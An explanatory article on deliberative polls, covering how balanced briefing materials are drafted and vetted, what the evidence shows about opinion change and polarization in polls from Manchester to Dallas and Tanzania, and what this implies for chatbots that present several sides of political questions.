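# Balanced briefings in deliberative polls and even-handed chatbots on contested political questions

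## How a deliberative poll works and what its briefing materials are for

A chatbot asked whether the government should tax carbon emissions can argue for a side, decline to give a view, or set out the case for several positions and leave the choice to the user. The last approach comes closest to even-handedness, which roughly means treating opposing political views equally, though AI companies define the word in different ways. It is also difficult in practice, because somebody has to decide which positions count, which arguments best represent each one, and whether the result is fair, and even a fair answer may change the user's mind.

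Political scientists have faced these difficulties for more than thirty years in deliberative polling. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced materials on an issue, have them discuss it in moderated small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The materials, called a balanced briefing, present the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. People who disagree about the proposals vet the briefing. The briefing is the part of the procedure most like what a chatbot produces when it lays out several sides.

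### Origins and rational ignorance

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, first proposed the method in the *Atlantic Monthly* in August 1988, according to the online case library Participedia. The first poll, on crime, took place in Manchester, England, in April 1994. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling?* reports more than 150 polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

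Fishkin wanted to fix a weakness of ordinary polls, that many people who answer them have barely thought about the question. The economist Anthony Downs had explained why in 1957 with his idea of rational ignorance. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) summarizes his argument that people have little reason to spend time forming a good view, because one person's view has at best a minuscule effect on policy. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, reports that in American surveys roughly half of respondents either admit that they do not know where the two main parties stand on an issue or place the Republicans to the left of the Democrats.

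Some political scientists argue that people's limited knowledge of political issues does little harm. They say people either use shortcuts to reach the views they would hold if they knew more, or make mistakes that cancel out across the population. A deliberative poll tests this argument, because if the average opinion changes once people have learned about an issue, their mistakes were not cancelling out.

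### The procedure

Organizers begin by interviewing a random sample. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, reject volunteers and quotas because only random selection gives every citizen an equal chance of a place and lets researchers calculate a margin of error. In Manchester, interviewers reached 869 registered voters, a response rate of 74 per cent, and gave them the first questionnaire before inviting them to the event. Those invited were offered an expenses-paid weekend, £50 and the chance to appear on television, and 301 attended. The participants knew somewhat more about law and politics than those who did not attend, but the two groups differed significantly on only 14 of 102 items.

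Organizers send participants the briefing in the weeks before the event. When participants arrive, they are assigned at random to small groups, which had ten to twenty members in Manchester. A trained moderator keeps the discussion civil, encourages the shy, restrains the talkative and makes sure the group discusses every major argument in the briefing. Each group also writes questions for experts and politicians with opposing views, who answer them in plenary sessions. The Manchester participants spent five and a half hours in their small groups and five hours questioning panels, including one of MPs from the three largest parties.

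At the end, participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in confidence. Groups aren't asked for a verdict and have to agree only on which questions to ask the panel. Fishkin and Luskin think the confidentiality may limit the pressure to conform that psychologists have found in mock juries.

Many polls add a control group, a separate random sample that answers the same questionnaires over the same period without deliberating. It lets researchers rule out a news event as the cause of a change in opinion. A poll in Pennsylvania in June 2025 had 175 participants and 502 controls, according to *America in One Room* (2025). The Manchester poll had no randomly assigned control group, so its results are weaker evidence about the effects of deliberation.

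Even with a good control group, researchers can measure only the effect of the whole process, from the invitation to the last questionnaire. That includes weeks of reading the news more closely and talking to relatives, as well as conversations in the hotel bar. Fishkin and Luskin listed the briefing's own effect among the questions they had not yet answered. They do report one suggestive result from a Danish poll held before the 2000 referendum on the euro, where researchers also tested participants' knowledge on arrival. In the weeks at home, supporters and opponents of the euro had each learned more of the facts that suited their own side. During the weekend, each group learned facts it had been avoiding. It seems that sending people a balanced booklet does not ensure that they take it in evenly. A chatbot's user is usually in the same position as those Danes at home, with no moderator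 or opponent present.

### How organizers make a briefing

Accounts differ on who writes the briefing materials. Fishkin (2018) describes an advisory committee, whose members hold differing views, that sets the agenda and creates the materials. Fishkin and Luskin describe the committee as checking a draft for balance and accuracy. For the Manchester poll, the newspaper *The Independent* drafted the booklet with help from the Kettering Foundation, which had long experience of running citizens' discussion groups. The organizers also drew on focus groups.

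Elliott (2005), a practitioner's manual in *Participatory Methods Toolkit*, gives the fullest instructions for writing briefing materials. The drafters first consult people on various sides of the issue to identify the courses of action open to the public. For each option, they write a short description, explain what it would mean for the communities, governments and industries it affects, and list its pros and cons in ordinary language. Elliott advises including at least three options, since two tend to polarize the discussion, and writing so that a reader with eight years of schooling can follow. The drafters should then test the text on members of the public to see whether supporters of every side find the options equally credible.

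Objections from the advisory committee usually lead to another draft, and Elliott notes that several drafts are common. Committee members also vouch for the finished text by letting the organizers print their names in it, and a member who is unhappy with the text can refuse. When electric utilities in Texas polled their customers in the late 1990s, they went further and had committees of consumers, environmentalists, shareholders, oil companies and large industrial users assemble the briefing. Every committee produced a document that all its members accepted as fair and balanced.

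South Korea managed without that agreement in 2017, when its government held a deliberative poll of 471 citizens on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Participedia describes the poll's 70-page sourcebook. The organizing committee wrote the chapters on the procedure and on the science and history of nuclear power. Supporters and opponents of the reactors each wrote a chapter of arguments, and the printers reversed the order of those two chapters in a random half of the copies. A panel of experts checked the numbers in both chapters but not the rest of the arguments. Neither side can therefore complain that someone else has summarized its case badly, but a misleading argument can stay in the sourcebook as long as it contains no wrong figures.

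In either design, the drafters choose what to debate. Fishkin and Luskin say that briefings cover the proposals prominent in elite-level discussion, so an idea that no party or lobby is promoting may well be absent, even if the briefing treats the others fairly. This choice also affects the results, because organizers base the questionnaire largely on the briefing.

### A proposal from a real briefing

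In September 2021, nearly a thousand Americans deliberated online about climate and energy. *America in One Room* (Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy, 2021), their briefing book, puts each proposal in a box beside the arguments for and against it. One proposal would let the country keep using some fossil fuels after it reaches net zero, the point at which it removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. The exemption would cover medicines, plastics, farm chemicals and other goods that manufacturers can currently make only from fossil fuels. The arguments are paraphrased below.

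| For | Against |
|---|---|
| Nothing known can replace oil as a raw material here, and the US should not fall behind in these industries. It can offset the emissions. | The US cannot ask other countries to make hard choices that it refuses to make itself. |
| Supplying the chemical industry alone with renewable electricity would take two to three times the new renewable capacity expected by 2030. | The US should start a crash program to replace as much of this raw material as possible, and use far less plastic. |
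| Forests and machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air make net zero possible even with some fossil fuel left. | |

The two columns differ in length, and only the arguments in favor include a number, so the drafters evidently did not take balance to mean the same count of points on each side. They presented arguments for and against only on policy. The background chapters state as fact that human activity is warming the planet, and say that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree. They also use net zero as the reference point for the whole discussion, on the ground that most nations have already accepted the goal. That choice of frame is defensible, but a participant who thought the goal mistaken could reasonably have objected to it.

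A briefing can also be balanced but uninformative. Matthews (2007), in *Did the deliberation deliver?*, examined the materials for a poll held across the European Union that year. They gave three points for and three against in each policy area, and both Eurosceptic and pro-European politicians had scrutinized them. Matthews accepted that the overviews were well balanced, but complained that the 25 pages contained almost no statistics and little about the EU's actual policies. At the end of the weekend, one group's top question for the experts was what the European Parliament's role was.

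Organizers tend to answer charges of bias by citing the vetting and participants' ratings. When a webinar audience asked about bias in the 2021 climate poll, Stanford University replied that 83 per cent of participants had found the briefing valuable in clarifying their positions, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 80 per cent of Republicans. The similar figures across parties are mildly reassuring, but the vetting is better evidence of balance, because people can find a slanted document valuable, particularly if they do not know what it leaves out.

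### Measuring a change of opinion

Net change is the shift in a group's average opinion. Individual change is the shift in each person's opinion, and much of it can cancel out in the average. If one participant goes from 3 to 7 on a ten-point scale and another goes from 7 to 3, both have changed their minds but the net change is zero. In Manchester, average support for the death penalty barely moved, from 3.80 to 3.79 on a five-point scale, yet Luskin and colleagues found that only 58 per cent of participants gave the same answer both times. Some of that movement may not reflect thought, because people with weak opinions answer somewhat at random. Net change is less likely to be due to chance, because random answers tend to cancel out.

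The partisan gap is the difference between the average opinions of two parties' supporters. Suppose the supporters of two equally large parties rate a carbon tax from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favor).

| | Party A | Party B | Everyone | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| After, if both move toward the middle | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| After, if both warm to the tax | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
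| After, if only Party B moves | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 3 |

The gap and the overall average can change independently. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* counts any narrowing of the gap as depolarization, whether one party moves or both do. By that definition, the last row of the table shows both the most depolarization and the largest gain in support for the tax. A report that deliberation "reduced polarization" therefore doesn't show whether both sides moved or only one.

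### Balance of input and neutrality of effect

A briefing can be neutral in two senses. It has balance of input if the organizers present each side's best arguments and get the facts right. It has neutrality of effect if participants' average opinion is the same after the briefing as before.

Deliberative polls aim to give participants balanced information, but they routinely shift overall opinion toward one side of an issue. In Manchester, 35 of the 52 policy and factual-belief items showed a significant net change. Twelve of the 16 items on punishment moved significantly, all toward less punitive views. The Independent's *New-style poll reveals people's real opinions* reported that the share who thought prison an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent. *The Kaposvár Deliberative Poll* (Fishkin, Lengyel and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2008 poll on unemployment in a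 poor region of Hungary, where stakeholders with different points of view had supervised the briefing. The average response rose from 0.49 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 (protect industries from foreign competition) to 1 (open the market fully). Participants also came to see finding a job as more of an individual responsibility, while their support for benefits for people unable to work rose. In Texas, according to *Listening to Customers*, neither the utilities nor their regulators had anticipated the results.

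The designers regard such shifts as a sign that the method works. Luskin and colleagues argue that if opinions did not usually move, a deliberative poll would reveal nothing more than an ordinary poll. Their position follows from rational ignorance. If people start out knowing little, there is no special reason to treat their starting average as neutral, and a briefing that left it unchanged might only preserve their mistakes. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that presents both sides of a question well may still shift its users' average opinion, and that shift alone would not show that the answer was slanted.

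A shift in opinion would not show that the answer was fair, either. Participants will move toward one side if they had been missing good arguments for it, but also if the drafters left out good arguments for the other side. The opinion figures look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires having people who know the subject and disagree about it review the text. An unchanged average doesn't show that the text was fair either, since a slanted text can persuade some readers and annoy just as many others into moving the opposite way.

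## What happens to opinions in full deliberative polls

The Manchester results describe the sample as a whole. The most detailed evidence on how deliberation affects people who start on opposite sides comes from America in One Room, a national deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that the partisan gap narrowed on most of the questions that had divided Democrats and Republicans most sharply. It usually narrowed because one party moved, or because both moved in the same direction and one moved further.

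### America in One Room

NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, recruited registered voters from its standing national panel. Of the 526 who came to Dallas for the long weekend, 523 completed the final questionnaire. A control group of 844 came from the same panel. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and questioned experts on each topic. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). Many of the proposals came from presidential candidates, but the briefing left out which candidate or party backed them.

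Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 as cases of extreme partisan polarization. To qualify, a proposal had to meet two criteria:

- At least 15 per cent of each party's members chose the most extreme answer, with Democrats at one end of the scale and Republicans at the other.
- Most of the party members who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme.

The proposal to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law known as Obamacare, easily met both criteria. Before the weekend, 48 per cent of Republicans gave repeal a 10 and 58 per cent of Democrats gave it a 0.

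The paper's text reports that the gap narrowed on 22 proposals, but the party averages in its tables show 23. The paper classes 19 as statistically significant, including rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. The narrowing on that proposal was not significant, but the Republican average crossed the midpoint to join the Democrats in favor. The control group hardly changed, and 20 of the 26 results were significant compared with it. The table shows a selection of the proposals, including all three on which the gap widened. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 from the result of subtracting the averages.

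| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Keep protecting people whose parents brought them to the US illegally as children (DACA) | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 8.9 → 9.1 | 3.7 → 4.5 | 5.2 → 4.5 |
| Require zero-emission cars, trucks and buses | 6.9 → 6.1 | 3.3 → 3.2 | 3.7 → 2.9 |
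| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.2 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.1 → 3.3 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.4 → 6.5 | 4.6 → 4.6 | 1.7 → 1.9 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |

None of the three increases was statistically significant, so it's fairer to say that deliberation left those gaps alone than that it widened them.

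People in both parties who had started at 0 or 10 moved toward the middle on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement is arithmetic, since someone at 10 can only stay there or move down. But the same was true of the controls, and the gap between the two extremes narrowed significantly more among participants on all 26 proposals. Participants also came to like the other party more. On a feeling thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the controls' ratings stayed the same.

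### Which way opinions moved

On the refugee proposal, the Republican average fell from 7.05 to 4.72 and the Democratic average from 3.30 to 2.39. The gap shrank from 3.75 to 2.33, but both parties moved against the proposal, and Democrats ended further from the midpoint than they began. Republican support for cutting refugee numbers dropped from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition grew from 58% to 75%.

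The tables mark both parties' movements as significant on seven of the 26 proposals, and on all seven the parties moved in the same direction. On most of the others, only one party moved significantly. These results offer almost no support for the idea that balanced materials lead partisans to move toward each other.

On immigration, balanced input produced a strong shift towards sympathy for immigrants and refugees, among Republicans on all five polarized proposals and among Democrats on four. Support among Republicans for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US fell from 79 to 40 per cent. On climate and energy, Republican support rose for the Paris agreement and for taxes or other market incentives to cut emissions, Democratic support fell for compulsory zero-emission vehicles, and neither party's view of the Green New Deal changed significantly. On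 economic questions, mostly Democrats moved away from their original positions. Their support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82 to 59 per cent and their support for the newborns' bond from 62 to 21, after discussions in which they worried about the national debt and about imposing one wage on places with different costs.

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) put these movements on a common scale by averaging each participant's answers to the 26 polarized questions. They first reversed some answers so that 0 was always the most liberal and 10 the most conservative.

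| Issue area | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 questions | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

By the end of the weekend the sample had moved well to the left on immigration and foreign policy, slightly to the left on health care and the environment, and to the right on the economy, even though the briefings on all these topics had gone through the same vetting. The small overall shift to the left therefore depends heavily on the agenda. With more economic proposals and fewer about immigration, the overall shift could have been to the right. It would be a mistake to judge a briefing, or a chatbot, by whether its effects cancel out across whatever questions someone happened to ask.

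Opinion has also moved both ways in more recent polls. After the Pennsylvania poll of June 2025, support for more in-person early voting was up from 61 to 71 per cent, mainly because of Republicans, according to Good Good Good's *This study put 200 voters together for days on end*. Support for stricter voter ID rose from 68 to 73 per cent, with the largest shift among Democrats, while support for free tuition at public colleges fell from about 60 to 46 per cent. Votebeat (2025) reported that Democrats' support for requiring photo ID obtained with proof of citizenship rose from under half to 57 per cent. These figures need some caution, because with 175 participants a five-point shift is about nine people.

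Deliberation does not resolve every partisan disagreement. The third America in One Room poll, held online before the 2024 presidential election, covered electoral reform and left the parties far apart on the Electoral College, the system by which states choose the president. Larry Diamond, a political scientist and one of the organizers, said in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* that this had not surprised him, because the parties' interests obviously diverge on that issue. That seems right, since a better briefing can do less when people disagree because they would gain or lose from a reform than when they disagree because they have missed an argument.

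### The law of group polarization

Much earlier research on small groups suggested that the gap would grow. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the tendency of groups to end a discussion with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned toward the "law of group polarization." Fishkin and colleagues describe two causes from his work. One is an imbalance in the arguments. If eight people out of ten favor a carbon tax, most of the arguments will be for it, and some will be new even to its supporters. The other is social comparison, in which people who want the group's approval adjust their views to match it or go a little further.

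Research on partisans gives another reason for pessimism. In experiments by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, people argued against evidence for the other side and accepted evidence for their own without much scrutiny. Psychologists call this directional reasoning because the person starts from the conclusion. A balanced briefing could therefore push the parties further apart, as each side would find more arguments for its own view and more to be annoyed by.

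Fishkin and colleagues expected their design to counter both tendencies. They draw on the psychologist Ziva Kunda's distinction between directional reasoning and reasoning that aims at accuracy. Kunda concluded that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments or be evaluated, or when they think their judgment will affect someone's life. Participants in a deliberative poll have to give reasons to strangers from the other party and agree on good questions for the experts. In Dallas they could also send questions to neutral fact checkers. Fishkin and colleagues assume that many partisans formed their opinions from one side's arguments and had never seriously considered the other side's. If these partisans begin to aim at accuracy, they should move toward the other party, because the arguments they have missed support its positions.

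The rest of the design deals with Sunstein's two causes. The briefing and the mixed panels broaden the pool of arguments. Because there is no show of hands and the questionnaire is confidential, participants have less to gain from going along with the group. The paper explains the warmer feelings between the parties with psychologist Gordon Allport's contact hypothesis, which holds that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice if the two groups have equal status, common goals, reason to cooperate and the support of an institution. Writing a joint question for a panel of experts meets these conditions fairly well.

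The results are consistent with this account but don't establish it. Everyone in Dallas got the whole package, so the poll can't show which parts mattered, though Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little. Most of Kunda's conditions also involve other people. Someone who asks a chatbot about refugee policy doesn't usually expect to defend a view to anyone. If that expectation is what makes partisans reason carefully, the same arguments may have a different effect when a chatbot presents them.

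### What happens inside the groups

One poll is weak evidence against a supposed law. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues therefore examined 21 past deliberative polls, mostly American and British, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They checked each group on each issue it discussed, 2,601 group-issue pairs in all, for three distortions that critics of deliberation fear.

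The researchers put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. If M1 is a group's average before the discussion and M2 its average afterward, its polarization is

P = (M2 − M1) × S

where S is 1 for a group that began above 0.5 and −1 for a group that began below it. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has moved toward the nearer extreme and scores 0.1, while a group that goes from 0.6 to 0.5 scores −0.1. Homogenization is the fall in the standard deviation of the members' opinions, which measures how spread out they are. Domination is the movement of the group's average toward the starting average of its socially advantaged members. The researchers calculated it separately for men, people with more education and people with higher incomes, and then for members with all three advantages.

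| Distortion | Pairs in which it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

These averages are tiny. In a group of 20 that started at 0.6, five people who each moved 0.1 toward neutral would produce a polarization score of −0.025. Individual opinions did change, though, with the average person moving by about 0.2 on the scale. Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants were mostly weighing arguments rather than just reacting to one another. They suspect that other kinds of citizens' meetings do worse when they ask for a verdict, encourage public votes or let people choose their groups.

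These results don't show that the law of group polarization is false. Groups moved toward the nearer extreme in 45 per cent of cases, so the pattern Sunstein described is common in deliberative polls, but no more common than its opposite. The measure also counts a group that swings from 0.6 to 0.1 as having moderated, even though it ends closer to an extreme than it began. And groups can still form a shared view when the questionnaire is confidential. Spotlight PA (2025) watched a group in Pennsylvania settle, after about 15 minutes, on the idea that requiring voters to show ID was acceptable if nothing prevented people from getting one. The group then decided to ask the experts whether the cost of an ID could count as a poll tax.

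Fishkin and Luskin have a stake in the method, so evidence from other researchers is useful. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, studied town hall meetings on the federal deficit that the organization AmericaSpeaks held in 19 American cities on one day in June 2010. AmericaSpeaks provided balanced reading and trained moderators, and it seated people at random at tables of about ten. The meetings were not deliberative polls, however, because AmericaSpeaks recruited participants through local groups rather than by random sampling. The study covered 2,793 people at 339 tables, who answered six questions about ways to cut the deficit. Most answered both on arrival and at the end of the day, and the rest answered only once.

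Because seating was random, Esterling and colleagues could measure how tablemates influenced one another. Some tables were more conservative than others by chance, and people at those tables moved to the right compared with people elsewhere, whatever their own politics. Liberal tables had the opposite effect. The researchers found no sign that like-minded people reinforced each other's views, which would have made conservatives react especially strongly to conservative tables and liberals to liberal ones. After separating out general moves left or right, they also found that people at the same table tended to change their minds together on particular proposals. Participants who found the discussion informative were more likely to move against their own side, with liberals becoming more favorable to spending cuts and conservatives to higher taxes on the rich. The researchers found the same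 pattern in a 2007 AmericaSpeaks event on health care in California.

This is a narrower result than the paper's title suggests. A conservative at a very conservative table still moved further right than a conservative at a mixed one, much as Sunstein's argument about the pool of arguments would predict. The study does rule out an extra push among the like-minded. It also shows that a participant's final opinion depends partly on which table they were assigned to. Random assignment evens this out across a whole deliberative poll, but not for an individual at a lopsided table.

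### What lasted and what faded

NORC surveyed the Dallas participants and the controls again in July 2020, in the weeks before the presidential election, and after it. By July most of the changes in policy views had disappeared, as the last column of the issue-area table shows. The score on immigration had moved about 70 per cent of the way back to its starting point, and the score on the economy almost 90 per cent. Health care was the exception among the participants' scores. But when Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with controls, there appeared to be no lasting effect on policy views overall. The warmer feelings toward the other party had faded in much the same way, during what Fishkin and colleagues call an extremely polarizing and nasty campaign.

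The effect on interest in politics was more lasting. Ten months later, participants were still more likely than controls to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and they followed the campaign more closely. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. The event had not taught them this, and their knowledge of it had not improved by the end of the weekend, so they seem to have learned it on their own. In October 2020, 91 per cent of participants and 86 per cent of controls said they would vote for one of the two main candidates or already had.

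In the follow-up, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28 points among participants and by only 4 among controls. Much of this difference may have nothing to do with deliberation, because the participants were already more liberal than the controls before the weekend, by a third of a point on the policy score, and included slightly fewer Republicans. After adjusting for starting views, party and demographics, the researchers estimated that the leftward shift over the weekend had raised the probability of intending to vote for Biden by about 2 percentage points, and by about 5 among people who began between 3 and 5 on the policy score. These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured influenced both how far people shifted and how they meant to vote. Esterling and colleagues declined to make a similar assumption in their own study because they said their design could not support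 it.

Fishkin and colleagues are not much troubled by the fading. They argue that a deliberative poll is meant to tell a government what the public thinks while the issues are fresh and people have heard the competing arguments, and that the poll has done this by Sunday afternoon. That is a fair answer for a consultation, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes balanced information will give citizens better-considered views for good, since the effects of four days of unusually thorough exposure had largely worn off within a year.

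### Who comes, and who informs them

Critics also ask whether the people who attend resemble the public. Luskin and colleagues concede that men, the young, the less educated and the socially marginal are underrepresented at such events. They consider it more relevant that people with the least interest in the topic and knowledge of it are underrepresented too. In Dallas the share of people with no more than a high school education was 11 percentage points lower among participants than among controls.

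A control group answers part of this objection. Because researchers compare how much each group changed, a sample that starts out left-leaning will not by itself produce a leftward shift. But people willing to spend a long weekend talking politics may also be unusually willing to change their minds, and comparing changes cannot correct for that. Fishkin and colleagues looked for signs of this. Before the event, participants and controls gave almost identical answers about whether people who strongly disagree with them have good reasons and think clearly, and the two groups did not differ significantly on five of seven questions of general political knowledge. These results are somewhat reassuring, although it is easier to say that opponents have good reasons than to be persuaded by them.

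The organizers' influence is harder to rule out. They choose the proposals, approve the briefing, invite the experts and train the moderators, and a slant in any of these would push every group in the same direction. Research on homogenization, polarization and domination would miss such a slant because it examines how participants affect each other. The organizers point to the vetting, and to the more than 90 per cent of Dallas participants who strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. The rightward movement on the economy also supports their case, because organizers who wanted to push the sample left would be unlikely to want Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage to fall.

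None of this shows that the immigration sessions were balanced. The authors say they made every effort to balance them, and note that many participants talked about relatives or acquaintances who were undocumented. Such testimony may be what Republicans had been missing, but it may also have outweighed arguments about wages or border control that nobody in the room could put in such personal terms.

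The setting also influences participants. Researchers can see their confidential questionnaire answers, though other participants can't, and after days of hearing that open-mindedness is the point, some people may report being more open-minded than they feel. In Pennsylvania, participants also met Governor Josh Shapiro and leading state legislators outside the sessions, according to Helena, which convened the event. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) observed that the discussion took place in a very controlled environment, unlike anything most American voters regularly encounter.

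Organizers could test their own influence directly by having two committees draft separate briefings on the same proposals, recruiting a separate panel of experts for each briefing, and randomly assigning participants to one briefing and its panel. If both groups reached the same views, it would be much harder to argue that the drafters had steered them.

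## Experiments that separate the briefing from the discussion

A chatbot can supply something like the briefing for a deliberative poll, and it can answer follow-up questions somewhat as the experts do, but it can't supply a discussion among fellow citizens who disagree. The Dallas participants got all three. If their opinions changed mainly because of the discussion, deliberative polls are a poor guide to how a chatbot's balanced answers will affect people's opinions. A few experiments have tried to separate the parts, usually with an information-only condition, in which a group gets the briefing but has no discussion.

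### Natural gas in Tanzania

The cleanest of these experiments took place in Tanzania in 2015, after the discovery of gas reserves then valued at roughly fifteen times the country's GDP. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed 2,001 adults across the country about what to do with the gas. They randomly chose 702 respondents to watch a half-hour video on the pros and cons of the main policies. A panel that included researchers, industry representatives and politicians from all three major parties had approved the script. Sandefur and colleagues then invited 401 of the 702, also chosen at random, to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam. The 370 who came discussed the policies in groups of about 15 and questioned experts. That left 301 people with only the video and 1,299 with neither the video nor the event. Interviewers later reached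 93 per cent of the whole sample by phone.

One question asked whether Tanzanians should pay the full price for energy, so that the gas could earn money for roads, schools and clinics, or should use the gas mostly to make electricity cheap. According to the Center for Global Development's *Tanzania Poll Results*, 62 per cent of the control group preferred the revenue, compared with 65 per cent of those who had only watched the video and 76 per cent of those who had also deliberated. With about 300 people in the video group, the three-point difference between that group and the control group could easily be chance.

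The researchers also combined related questions into six indices. The table gives the effect on each in standard deviations, compared with people in places where nobody saw the video. An effect of 0.27 would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 61st.

| Index | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the gas rather than subsidize energy at home | −0.02 | 0.27 |
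| Save the revenue rather than spend it | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Pay some of the revenue to households in cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Spend on social services rather than infrastructure | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Require transparency and outside oversight | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge of the gas discovery | 0.13 | 0.33 |

People who watched the video learned something about the gas, but their average opinions stayed about the same. Those who deliberated shifted on every policy except saving, although the evidence on transparency is weaker. (The paper's text puts the effect on social spending at about 0.3, but its results table gives 0.13.) For selling the gas and for cash payments, the estimates are precise enough to rule out the video having as large an effect as the whole event, but not to rule out a small effect. On transparency, the video may have had as large an effect as the event.

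These are net changes, so the result doesn't show that no individual viewer changed their mind.

Sandefur and colleagues credit the shifts to deliberation rather than information. That goes a little further than the design supports, because the people who went to Dar es Salaam also got more information, including two days of access to experts. The researchers call the two groups' knowledge gains statistically indistinguishable, but estimates of 0.13 and 0.33 look rather different. The timing also favored the event, because when interviewers called in May, the deliberators had been home for about a month, while the others had seen the video about two months before.

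It is also unclear how the discussion changed people's minds. By chance, some groups started out more supportive of a policy than others, but the researchers found no sign that participants moved toward the initial views of their group or its facilitator. The estimates for group members are imprecise and could miss a moderate influence. Taken at face value, they suggest that the discussion in Dar es Salaam got people to think about the arguments without pulling them toward the opinions of others in their group. If so, something other than a group of citizens might have a similar effect.

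### Airports and taxes in New Haven

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, separated out the discussion in a different way, inside a deliberative poll held near New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. The 132 participants considered whether the regional airport should expand, maintain or end its passenger service, and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses.

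The researchers used what they call a split-half design. Everyone received briefing materials on both issues before the weekend. On Saturday morning, a random half of the small groups discussed the airport and questioned experts about it, while the other half did the same for revenue sharing. Everyone then answered the questionnaire again before the two halves swapped topics. At that midpoint, both halves had received the same briefing and differed only in which issue they had deliberated about.

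The next table shows how far each half had moved since the first interview, on indices that run from −1 to 1.

| Direction of change | Discussed the airport first | Discussed revenue sharing first |
|---|---|---|
| Away from local control of taxes, toward voluntary or state-encouraged sharing | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| Away from expanding the airport's service, toward ending it | 0.17 | 0.09 |

On revenue sharing, almost all the change in opinion came from people who had just discussed it. The other half's opinions moved by 0.32 when they discussed it in the afternoon. On the airport, the difference between the halves was small enough to be due to chance, and neither half's views changed much during the rest of the weekend. Farrar and colleagues conclude that most of the change on the airport had happened at home, between the invitation and the event. They attribute some of it to the booklet and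 suspect that much of it came from one-sided conversations with friends, family and coworkers.

They found a similar pattern in how people ranked the options. Suppose the options on revenue sharing run in a line from full local control to compulsory sharing. Someone whose favorite is at one end should like the others less the further away they are. If everyone's ranking fits the same line, majority votes can't go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Among participants who discussed revenue sharing first, the proportion whose rankings fit a common line rose from 47 to 78 per cent by the midpoint, compared with a rise from 56 to 63 per cent among those still waiting to discuss it. Discussion seems to have led more people to see the options in the same order, even where they disagreed about which was best.

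Farrar and colleagues think the results for the two issues differed because the airport was more familiar. In the previous year the region's main daily newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport and mentioned revenue sharing seven times, so people had already heard most of the arguments about the airport. This explanation is plausible, and they say earlier polls also tended to find smaller changes on prominent issues, but a comparison of two issues in one region can't establish it.

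The experiment isolates the effect of a morning of formal deliberation, which included both the expert panel and the small groups. Because every participant received a briefing, the experiment can't show what effect the briefing had on its own.

In the Tanzanian study, Fishkin and his co-authors nevertheless cite New Haven as an earlier finding that theirs confirms. This is reasonable for revenue sharing, since people who had the booklet but had not yet discussed the subject hardly changed their views. It is a poor description of the airport results, because the original paper found that most of the change on that issue came before any formal discussion began.

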